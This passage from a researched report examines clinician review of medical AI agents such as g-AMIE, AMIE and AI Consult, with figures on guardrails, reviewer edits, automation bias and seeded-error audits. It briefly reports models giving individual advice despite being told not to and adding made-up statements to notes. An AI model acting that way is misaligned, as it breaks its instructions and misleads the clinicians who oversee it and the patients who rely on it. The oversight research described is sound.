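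Vedadi and colleagues define individual advice as any diagnosis, or any recommendation tailored to the patient, including tests and lifestyle changes. Worried patients press for an answer, and a model tuned to be helpful may give one even if told not to, so a second program, the guardrail agent, checks every message before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the message, making at most three attempts so that the patient isn't kept waiting.

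To test the guardrail, the researchers had three medical students label 1,309 messages from 100 earlier AMIE chats. The guardrail agreed with about 96% of the labels. But at 13 messages per chat, it would misjudge at least one message in about 41% of chats if errors were independent (1 − 0.96^13). Few of those errors would let advice through, because some would be false alarms and the interviewing agent already avoids most advice. The labels are also uncertain, since the students initially agreed only 80% of the time.

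When the chat ends, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard four-part medical record. The subjective part holds what the patient reports, and the objective part holds measurements such as a home blood-pressure reading. The assessment lists the likely diagnoses, and the plan gives the next steps. The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript, uses them to work out the diagnoses and the plan, and then drafts a plain-language message to the patient. The agent writes "N/A" where the chat contains no information.

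Ten outpatient doctors helped design the review screen. In one-hour sessions, they explained how they take over a patient from a colleague and sketched the screen they would want. They asked for the SOAP format, the full conversation and the ability to edit. The finished screen has the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit every part of the note and the draft message, then either sends the message or asks the patient to have a follow-up consultation.

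### The test with simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 written cases. The actors went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's oversight, and this working relationship inspired g-AMIE. All the clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note and message.

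Twenty more experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. They were instructed to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 doctors rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
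| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Correct management steps covered | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The raters found no case in which g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings. The physicians definitely gave such advice in 15% of cases. Before the reviewing doctor had seen the case, one physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test because her dose needed adjusting.

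An AI rater running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that g-AMIE uses, produced the figures for correct diagnoses and management steps. Using the same model could have biased the ratings towards g-AMIE, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap in diagnosis, because comparing a diagnosis with a known answer is fairly simple and the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses.

The 38.5% matters more for the design of review. Each case came with a list of correct tests, treatments, referrals and follow-ups, and g-AMIE's plans contained well under half of them. A doctor would not necessarily order everything on such a list, but the human raters often found tests and treatments missing, and several plans failed to send the patient for more urgent care when the case required it. The screen could show a checklist for the suspected condition and mark the steps that the plan leaves out.

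Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text. The consultation time came from an earlier AMIE study with different doctors and partly different conditions, and typing is a slow way to take a history. The 40% figure also excludes follow-up consultations, which the reviewers requested in 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases. If each follow-up takes as long as a full consultation, the saving falls to about a third, and a doctor could handle about 1.5 times as many patients as with full consultations alone.

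### When the reviewer makes the plan worse

Independent raters judged that the reviewer's edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis in 13 of g-AMIE's 60 cases (21.7%) and improved it in only four. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. The raters also thought that the reviewer had not suitably edited the message to the patient in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

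Vedadi and colleagues point out that g-AMIE's diagnoses were better than the clinicians' to begin with, which left more room for edits to make them worse. The raters may also have been wrong. Reviewers often deleted g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses to shorten the note, which might lower a rating without changing care. Reviewers said in interviews that they had adapted their wording for other clinicians and for billing as well as for the patient. A rater who had only the patient in mind could easily see such changes as pointless or harmful.

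The main caveat in the study is that the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way. The reviewers hadn't been trained to use the screen and couldn't question the patient, and the cases weren't set in a real clinic with known tests and appointments. Vedadi and colleagues therefore expect a trained team to do better. That is plausible, but the study gives no evidence of how much better, and practice could also make reviewers quicker to approve whatever they see.

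Reviewers' edits consistently removed statements that g-AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, and tended to improve its recommendations for follow-up. But they tended to worsen its choice of tests, which was already one of its strengths. Reviewers therefore seem to have helped most when they compared the note with the conversation or thought about what should happen next, and least when they replaced a reasonable choice of test with their own.

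The earlier formula for the share of plans that harm patients, *p*(1 − *fc*), assumes that reviewers never make a sound plan harmful. If they do so for a share *s* of the sound plans they review, the share of harmful plans becomes *p*(1 − *fc*) + (1 − *p*)*fs*. In the example of 1,000 cases, careful review of every plan reduced the number of harmful plans from ten to three. If the reviewers also make 1% of the 990 sound plans harmful, about 13 harmful plans reach patients, more than the ten without review. Review reduces the number of harmful plans only if *s* is below about 0.7%. For a better agent that makes one harmful plan in 1,000, the limit falls to 0.07%.

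A lower-quality diagnosis isn't necessarily harmful, so 21.7% is not an estimate of *s*. A review that slightly lowers average quality could also be worth having if it prevents a few disasters, and a study of 60 cases is too small to show whether it does. But the result undermines the assumption that a plan is at least as good after a doctor has changed it.

This suggests giving the reviewer a narrower job than rewriting the note. The reviewer could first check whether the facts match the conversation, whether anything urgent is missing and whether the follow-up is adequate. Software could produce separate versions for the patient, the medical record and billing, so that the reviewer doesn't spend time on wording. The reviewer must still be able to change a diagnosis or a drug. When they do, the screen should show the old and new versions together, and the software should apply the hospital's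 rules about doses and interactions to the reviewer's version as strictly as it did to the agent's.

### A doctor watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used live supervision to test AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

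One of seven specially trained doctors watched each chat over a video call, on which the patient shared their screen. The doctor had to stop the chat if the patient asked to stop, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was a potential for clinical harm, or if there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else. When the chat ended, the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

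No chat met the conditions for stopping, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six. In one case, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In a third, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The number of stops therefore understates what the supervisors contributed, and zero stops in 100 patients can't rule out rare, serious failures. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced in October that the study had passed peer review.

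AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, which next steps they might discuss with their doctor. It also wrote a full management plan for each patient, but the researchers withheld these plans from patients and doctors. The study therefore tested how doctors supervised AMIE's conversations, and provides little evidence about how safely they could supervise its treatment decisions.

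Eight weeks later, a panel used the medical records to determine each patient's final diagnosis. Among the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the right one for 90%, ranked it in the top three for 75%, and ranked it first for 56%. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the clinic's doctor could have read AMIE's list before reaching it. AMIE tended to be less accurate in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though the difference was not significant.

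In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), doctors who didn't know the source of each plan compared AMIE's plans with those of the clinic's doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but the clinic doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The paper attributes these advantages to information that AMIE lacked. The clinic's doctors could read the medical record, examine the patient and draw on their knowledge of the clinic. They also had AMIE's summary, so the two sets of plans were not independent.

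g-AMIE's screen shows the reviewer only a transcript and a note, which leave out most of the information in the patient's medical record. The reviewer can notice that a plan contradicts what the patient said, but not that the patient had the proposed scan last month. A review screen for real care needs to include the medical record.

Live supervision of this kind can't scale because each conversation needs its own doctor, and a second doctor then sees the patient. Suppose the supervising doctor spends half an hour setting up the call, watching the chat and talking to the patient afterwards. Supervising a chat before each of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits during the study would take 726 hours, or about 18 working weeks, in addition to the visits themselves. A doctor watching several chats at once could read only one at a time, and two patients might need help at the same moment. Brodeur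 and colleagues call the arrangement "resource intensive" and offer it as a gold standard for safety oversight.

Supervision also limited who could take part. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screens, and about 7% of those enrolled couldn't finish because of device problems. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. They also knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to test AMIE's limits or argue with it. Review after the chat would remove the need for screen sharing and might let people use their phones.

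### If nobody responds

The clinic's doctors received AMIE's transcript and summary before each appointment, but they could see the patient without reading either. In 16 of their 60 completed surveys, they said they had not had a chance to look. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE wasn't connected to the medical record, and some doctors disliked having to prepare twice for the same patient. When a trainee saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee and not to the senior doctor who oversaw the final plan. Doctors who did read the material called it helpful in 75% of their survey responses.

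An unread transcript did little harm in Boston because every patient had an appointment anyway. With g-AMIE, the patient gets no diagnosis or advice until a doctor responds. If an action needs approval, the software must not treat silence as approval, so a slow response can itself harm the patient.

The delay depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose one reviewer needs ten minutes per case on average and cases arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, a patient waits an average of 20 minutes for a decision if three cases arrive each hour, an hour if five arrive, and two hours if 5.5 arrive. Patients will therefore wait a long time if a hospital saves money by keeping its reviewers almost fully occupied, and a single difficult case can delay all the others.

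To prevent this, a hospital needs some spare reviewing time, and the software should put the most urgent cases first. As with a hard stop, each case needs a deadline, after which it goes to a second named clinician. The patient should know when to expect an answer and whom to call if they get worse in the meantime.

Taken literally, the rule against individual advice would stop g-AMIE from telling a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, since that advice is tailored to the patient. A version for real patients needs an exception for emergencies, because they can't wait for a clinician's review. Clinicians could approve a fixed emergency message in advance, and the software could send it immediately when certain symptoms appear and alert someone on duty.

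### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the original evidence because a summary can contain errors that can be found only by checking the source. In one of g-AMIE's cases, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so ranked gallbladder inflammation as less likely. The note was internally consistent, so a doctor could find the error only by reading the transcript. Links from the note to the patient's own words would let the reviewer check the important statements without reading the whole transcript.

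How much detail to show the reviewer is harder to settle. Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PCP-Bot* that clinicians rated longer summaries of simulated interviews as more useful. But g-AMIE's reviewers spent much of their effort shortening its notes, and complained that the account of the patient's symptoms often came as one large paragraph. Reviewers probably want plenty of information that they can scan quickly, with bullet points and a heading for each topic. Text may not be enough for later systems that consult by video, as AMIE did in the simulated consultations that Palepu (2026) reports in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*. The reviewer would need to see, for example, a rash that the agent had used to make its diagnosis.

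The reviewer also needs enough time to use the evidence. In interviews after the study, seven of g-AMIE's reviewers described editing as mentally demanding even though the format was familiar. A hospital should base its staffing on measured review times for each type of case, because hurried reviewers are likely to skip the transcript, which is the slowest part to read.

Clinicians must be able to do more than edit a plan's text. g-AMIE's reviewers could only send the message or request a follow-up, but they also wanted to order tests, arrange a call or send the patient straight to emergency care. Rejecting a plan should be as easy as approving it, and rejected cases should go to someone who has time to see the patient.

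Finally, the reviewer needs a way to reach the patient, because often only the patient knows the missing fact. Suppose an agent proposes a higher dose for a patient with high blood pressure, and the reviewer wonders whether she has been taking her tablets. With g-AMIE's two options, the reviewer must either guess or request a whole consultation to ask one question. The reviewer could instead type the question, have the agent ask the patient, and get the case back with the answer. The doctor should phone the patient about warning symptoms. The doctors interviewed after the g-AMIE study said they would always want to check some of those themselves, and in Boston a supervisor who could speak to the patient immediately ruled out a possible emergency.

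## Measuring whether clinicians catch bad plans and accept good ones

To learn how safe an agent will be under review, a hospital has to test it together with its reviewers, because reviewers remove some errors and add others, as g-AMIE's reviewers did. A good model can also lose most of its advantage when a doctor uses it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through six difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult GPT-4, 74% for those who had only their usual resources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

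### Errors removed and errors added

If clinicians review every plan, the earlier formula for the share of harmful plans simplifies to *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the share of plans that are bad before review, *c* is the share of bad plans that reviewers fix, and *s* is the share of good plans that reviewers turn into bad ones.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 plans are bad (*p* = 4%) and reviewers fix 60% of them, which leaves 16. If reviewers also spoil 3% of the 960 good plans, they add about 29 bad ones, and the bad share after review is 4.5%, which is worse than with no review. If they spoil only 1%, the bad share falls to 2.6%. Review breaks even when they spoil 2.5% of the good plans.

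Because bad plans differ in severity, a hospital should do this calculation separately for serious and minor errors.

Hospitals can easily record overrides, where a clinician rejects or changes the agent's plan, but the override rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose again that 4% of plans are bad. Reviewers who fix 60% of those and change 0.6% of the good plans override about 3% of all plans. Reviewers who miss every bad plan and change 3.1% of the good ones have the same override rate. The agreement rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the clinician would have made the same decision as the agent. It has a similar weakness if clinicians give their opinion only after seeing the plan, because a clinician who approves every plan without reading it has an agreement rate of 100%.

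To measure *c* and *s*, researchers need to know which plans were bad before clinicians reviewed them, and few plans in ordinary cases are bad. In 500 cases with 20 bad plans, reviewers might fix 12 of the 20 and spoil five of the other 480. The true value of *c* could then range from about 40% to 80%, and *s* from about 0.3% to 2.4%. These ranges are so wide that review could be very valuable or almost useless.

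### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence on how clinicians handle good and bad advice in ordinary practice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. With its tool, AI Consult, the clinician writes the plan and a language model checks it, so the roles of agent and reviewer are reversed. But the clinician still decides whether to accept the model's suggestions.

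Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and work without a doctor in the room. Each time an officer finishes a field in the medical record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reads the record and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning. The officer has to acknowledge it but can then leave the plan unchanged.

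Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

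Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group. If treatment was more likely to fail there with or without the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients.

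The tool did improve the written plans. When the panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult, and diagnoses improved by a similar amount. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in how often officers prescribed the right antibiotic, diagnosed high blood pressure or started treatment for it.

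The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. Officers ignored only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses they had followed the advice at least partly. Since nearly all the advice was sound, in many of these cases the officer had probably followed only part of it.

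*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. Physicians compared the notes from before and after the advice in 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%). Officers fully adopted 25 of these, partly adopted 42, and did not act on 48. Reviews of patient outcomes found no resulting harm.

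By this count, officers resisted only 42% of the harmful advice. This may slightly understate their resistance, because about a third of the harmful responses omitted an important possible diagnosis, and an officer who did nothing could be counted as adopting the omission. But the officers' own first notes contained safety problems far more often than the advice was harmful, in 547 visits (37%), and the advice fully or partly reduced the risk in 118 of them. Subtracting those 118 and adding the 67 cases of adopted harmful advice leaves about 496 visits with a safety problem, or 34%. This estimate is rough because some visits may be counted twice, but it shows that adopted errors can cancel more than half of the benefit.

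### Better decisions without a measurable change in outcomes

Before the randomised trial, Penda gave the newer version of the tool to about half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits. The study's main results were much more favourable than the trial's.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues' trial |
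|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | January to April | April to July |
| Visits or patients | 39,849 | 9,691 |
| Who rated the decisions | 108 physicians, 29 of them in Kenya | Six Kenyan family physicians |
| Effect on decisions | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Better ratings for diagnoses and treatment plans |
| Patient outcome, with and without the tool | Not feeling better after eight days: 3.8% and 4.3% | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% and 2.0% |
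| Patients with outcome data | About 39% | About 99% |

Although their headlines differ, both studies found better decisions but no significant difference in patient outcomes. The trial's evidence on outcomes is stronger because the trial reached nearly all of its patients.

The error reductions in the earlier study are also less certain than they look. Its figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. According to UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, such high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only moderately more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o,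 funded the study, and several of its staff were among the researchers.

Clinicians can make treatment errors in half of all visits while treatment fails in only one visit in 50, because most patients in primary care get better anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes the same point about conditions that resolve by themselves. Prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the cold still clears up. Other errors cause harm later, and a patient with untreated high blood pressure usually feels well two weeks after the visit.

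Suppose one treatment error in 50 causes a treatment failure within 14 days. Reducing errors from 57% of visits to 49% would then prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 150,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 18.6. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000 in each because its designers planned it to detect a halving of failures. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, estimates in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

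Only 136 of the trial's patients (1.5%) were over 55, so the trial provides very little evidence about older patients with several conditions, for whom a bad plan is more likely to do serious harm.

Researchers are more likely to detect a benefit if they choose an outcome that depends closely on the decision. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had mammograms read with or without AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and the reading workload was 44% lower. Readers could find more cancers overall and still miss some, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. These were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76).

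A hospital testing an agent that treats high blood pressure could follow this example. It could use the share of plans that are bad after review as its main measure, and track blood pressure, falls and kidney injuries over a longer period.

### What doctors do with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers often plant errors in a model's advice because natural ones are too rare to study efficiently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

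Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so some never saw the errors.

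The trial had no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether the training helped, only that it was not enough. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what the professionals achieved unaided.

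An experiment on mammograms found even larger effects. Sánchez recounts that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
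| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Similarly, a doctor reviewing a complete-looking care plan may not notice that it leaves out a blood test they might have thought of if they had written the plan alone.

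In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Having a second clinician check the first one's approval may therefore add less protection than it seems to if the second clinician sees the first one's answer before deciding.

None of these experiments gives a value of *c* that a hospital could use. The errors were far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate in a real agent, which may have made some participants suspicious and so reduced the effect. But no patient was at risk, so the participants may have been less careful than at work. The experiments do show that training and seniority are not enough protection.

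The evidence about hurried review is weaker. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which automation bias, strictly defined, occurred about 7% of the time, and time pressure did not make it more frequent. But the experiment had too few such errors to detect a modest change in frequency, and time pressure did appear to make them more severe.

### Loss of skill

Review could also become less effective over time if clinicians lose the skills they need to notice a bad plan. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In one randomised trial, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

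In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had become used to such software performed without it. According to Sánchez's summary, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced the software. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients (22.4%) they examined without it. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

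The strongest objection is that the study compared two periods without randomising anyone. The patients may have differed, or detection may have changed for an unrelated reason, such as the season. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts, and the results don't show whether doctors lost skill or made less effort. A doctor who expects the software to point things out may look less carefully when it is off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, which seems right. It justifies measuring clinicians' skill, but it is too early to assume that they are losing it.

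In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert on the model's first check fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end among clinicians with AI Consult. It stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians without the tool. Those with the tool seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out, although some may only have learned which details to write down. Because the tool was still running, the study did not measure how they would perform without it.

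The timing of the help may explain the difference. Colonoscopy software marks suspicious spots while the doctor is still searching, whereas AI Consult flags problems only after the clinician has written something. Agents that present a finished plan for approval are more like the colonoscopy software, so if this explanation is right, their reviewers are at greater risk of losing skill. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

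Reviewers need to be able to plan treatment themselves when the agent is wrong or unavailable. A hospital that knows only how well they work with the agent can't tell whether they have kept this skill. Sánchez proposes auditing clinicians' unassisted competence and monitoring how often they disagree with the software, and acknowledges that both measures still need testing.

### Selective alerts and warnings

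Alerts can direct a reviewer's attention to the plans most likely to be bad. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

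The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The planted errors in the Pakistani trial had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues might recover about half of such a loss, though the comparison is rough because the trials used different models. The trial of the cues can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

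The wording of a general warning may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran experiments set in a medical context and described the same error rate to participants as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error worked better. A review screen could therefore state that about one plan in 25 is wrong rather than that 96% are right.

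Selective alerts risk making reviewers less careful when they see green. In Korom and colleagues' study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, about 30% of visits contained an error whatever the colour. A hospital should measure how often plans without an alert are bad before it lets reviewers spend less time on them.

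Penda's team found in early testing that red alerts about missing details of the patient's history appeared too often for clinicians to realistically act on all of them. The team relaxed the threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. Clinicians still ignored many of the remaining alerts. In the first month, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, a share hardly lower than among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The share fell to 20% after Penda coached its clinicians, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how they ranked on unresolved alerts.

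This probably helped patients overall, since most of the alerts were sound. But this kind of ranking rewards clinicians for following the software even when it is wrong. A hospital that ranked reviewers by how rarely they rejected an agent's plans would train them to approve bad ones. Any such score should also credit clinicians for rejecting bad advice.

### Seeded errors and independent judgement

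Hospitals can use planted errors in routine review as well as in trials. The software occasionally inserts a plan with a known fault into the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer approves the plan, the software blocks it from reaching a patient. Either way, it then shows the reviewer the fault. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The hospital can measure what share of the planted faults its reviewers catch, and the reviewers have a reason to stay alert.

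Suppose ten reviewers each see 200 plans a week, and 2% of those plans contain planted faults. The hospital collects 40 results a week, and after a month it can estimate the catch rate to within about eight percentage points. At four minutes per plan, reviewing the planted plans takes the team less than three hours a week. The faults should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including omissions. The hospital should also include plans that a panel has judged to be good, and check whether reviewers reject them or make them worse. Otherwise reviewers could raise their catch rate by rejecting anything slightly unusual.

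Another remedy is for clinicians to record their own decision before they see the agent's. This should prevent the agent's plan from anchoring their thinking, but there is limited evidence that it improves decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial of workflows in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both workflows led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither was shown to be better than the AI alone. Deciding first may still protect against wrong advice, but an average score would barely reflect this if most of the advice was correct.

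The bigger obstacle is time. In the earlier example, a clinician needed five minutes to handle a case without the agent. If clinicians spend those five minutes deciding on a plan and then another minute comparing it with the agent's, review takes longer than working without the agent. Doing this for a random tenth of 1,000 cases would take ten hours, which is reasonable when the agent could save up to 83. The hospital could also use those cases to measure regularly how often clinicians agree with the agent when its plan hasn't influenced them, and how well they can still plan treatment themselves.

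## Explaining the agent's choice to the clinician

A clinician without time to plan every case independently has to judge the agent's plan partly by the reasons it shows. For safety, those reasons should help the clinician notice when a plan is wrong and say what to change. Many explanations are easy to read but don't help with either task.

Fox and Khan proposed several requirements for healthcare agents, and three of them apply to explaining a choice to the clinician. An agent is intelligible if clinicians and patients can interact with it naturally and cooperatively. It is justifiable if it has an understandable rationale for every recommendation, and particularly for every automated action, in as much detail as the user may reasonably want. It is controllable if the user can modify its assumptions and goals and it adapts safely. A screen that explains the agent's choice can meet the first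 two requirements without meeting the third. If a doctor sees that the agent wrongly assumed normal kidney function, she needs a way to correct the assumption and get a new plan.

### Four explanations of one wrong plan

Suppose a 68-year-old man takes ramipril for high blood pressure. Over six weeks his average home reading rises from 132/80 to 156/92, and the agent proposes adding indapamide. The plan is wrong because he has started taking ibuprofen for a painful knee, and his ibuprofen use is recorded only in a physiotherapist's letter. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and combining it with ramipril and a diuretic can injure the kidneys. He should stop the ibuprofen and measure his blood pressure again. The table uses invented entries to show four ways the agent might explain its proposal.

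| Explanation | What the doctor sees | What she can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against each option | For: a second type of drug usually lowers pressure more than a higher dose. Against: can raise blood sugar. Other drugs that raise pressure: none recorded. | Whether each fact is true and where it came from | Any argument that the plan's writers left out |
| Scores for influential features | Systolic pressure 0.46; already takes ramipril 0.21; age 0.12 | Whether the values are correct, and whether an irrelevant feature has a high score | Why a feature favours this drug, and any fact the model never received |
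| Cited guideline passages | A passage advising a second drug if pressure stays above target on the first | Whether the passage is genuine, current and relevant | Passages the agent didn't retrieve, such as advice to look for drugs that raise pressure |
| Written reasoning | Pressure has risen despite ramipril. No other medicine explains the rise, so a second drug is appropriate. | Whether each statement matches the record | Whether these statements led to the plan |

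The arguments give the doctor the most control. If she changes "none recorded" to "ibuprofen", the software recalculates the support for each option, provided the plan's writers included an argument about such drugs.

Feature scores are the least useful explanation for the clinician. Developers often calculate them with methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to one prediction. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that such scores identify the most influential inputs but not the associations the model has learned. A doctor would expect blood pressure to score highest here, so seeing that it did would probably reassure her about a bad plan.

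Even if the guideline citation is accurate, the plan would still be wrong, because the cited passage applies only when nothing else has raised the pressure.

The written reasoning contains a false statement about other medicines, and a doctor who checked it could find the letter. But the statement reads like the result of a search, so she may think she doesn't need to do one.

None of the four formats reliably shows a fact that the agent overlooked, so the screen should also list the medicines, results and letters new since the last decision and mark those the agent did not use. The physiotherapist's letter would then appear on the list.

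### Experiments with wrong advice

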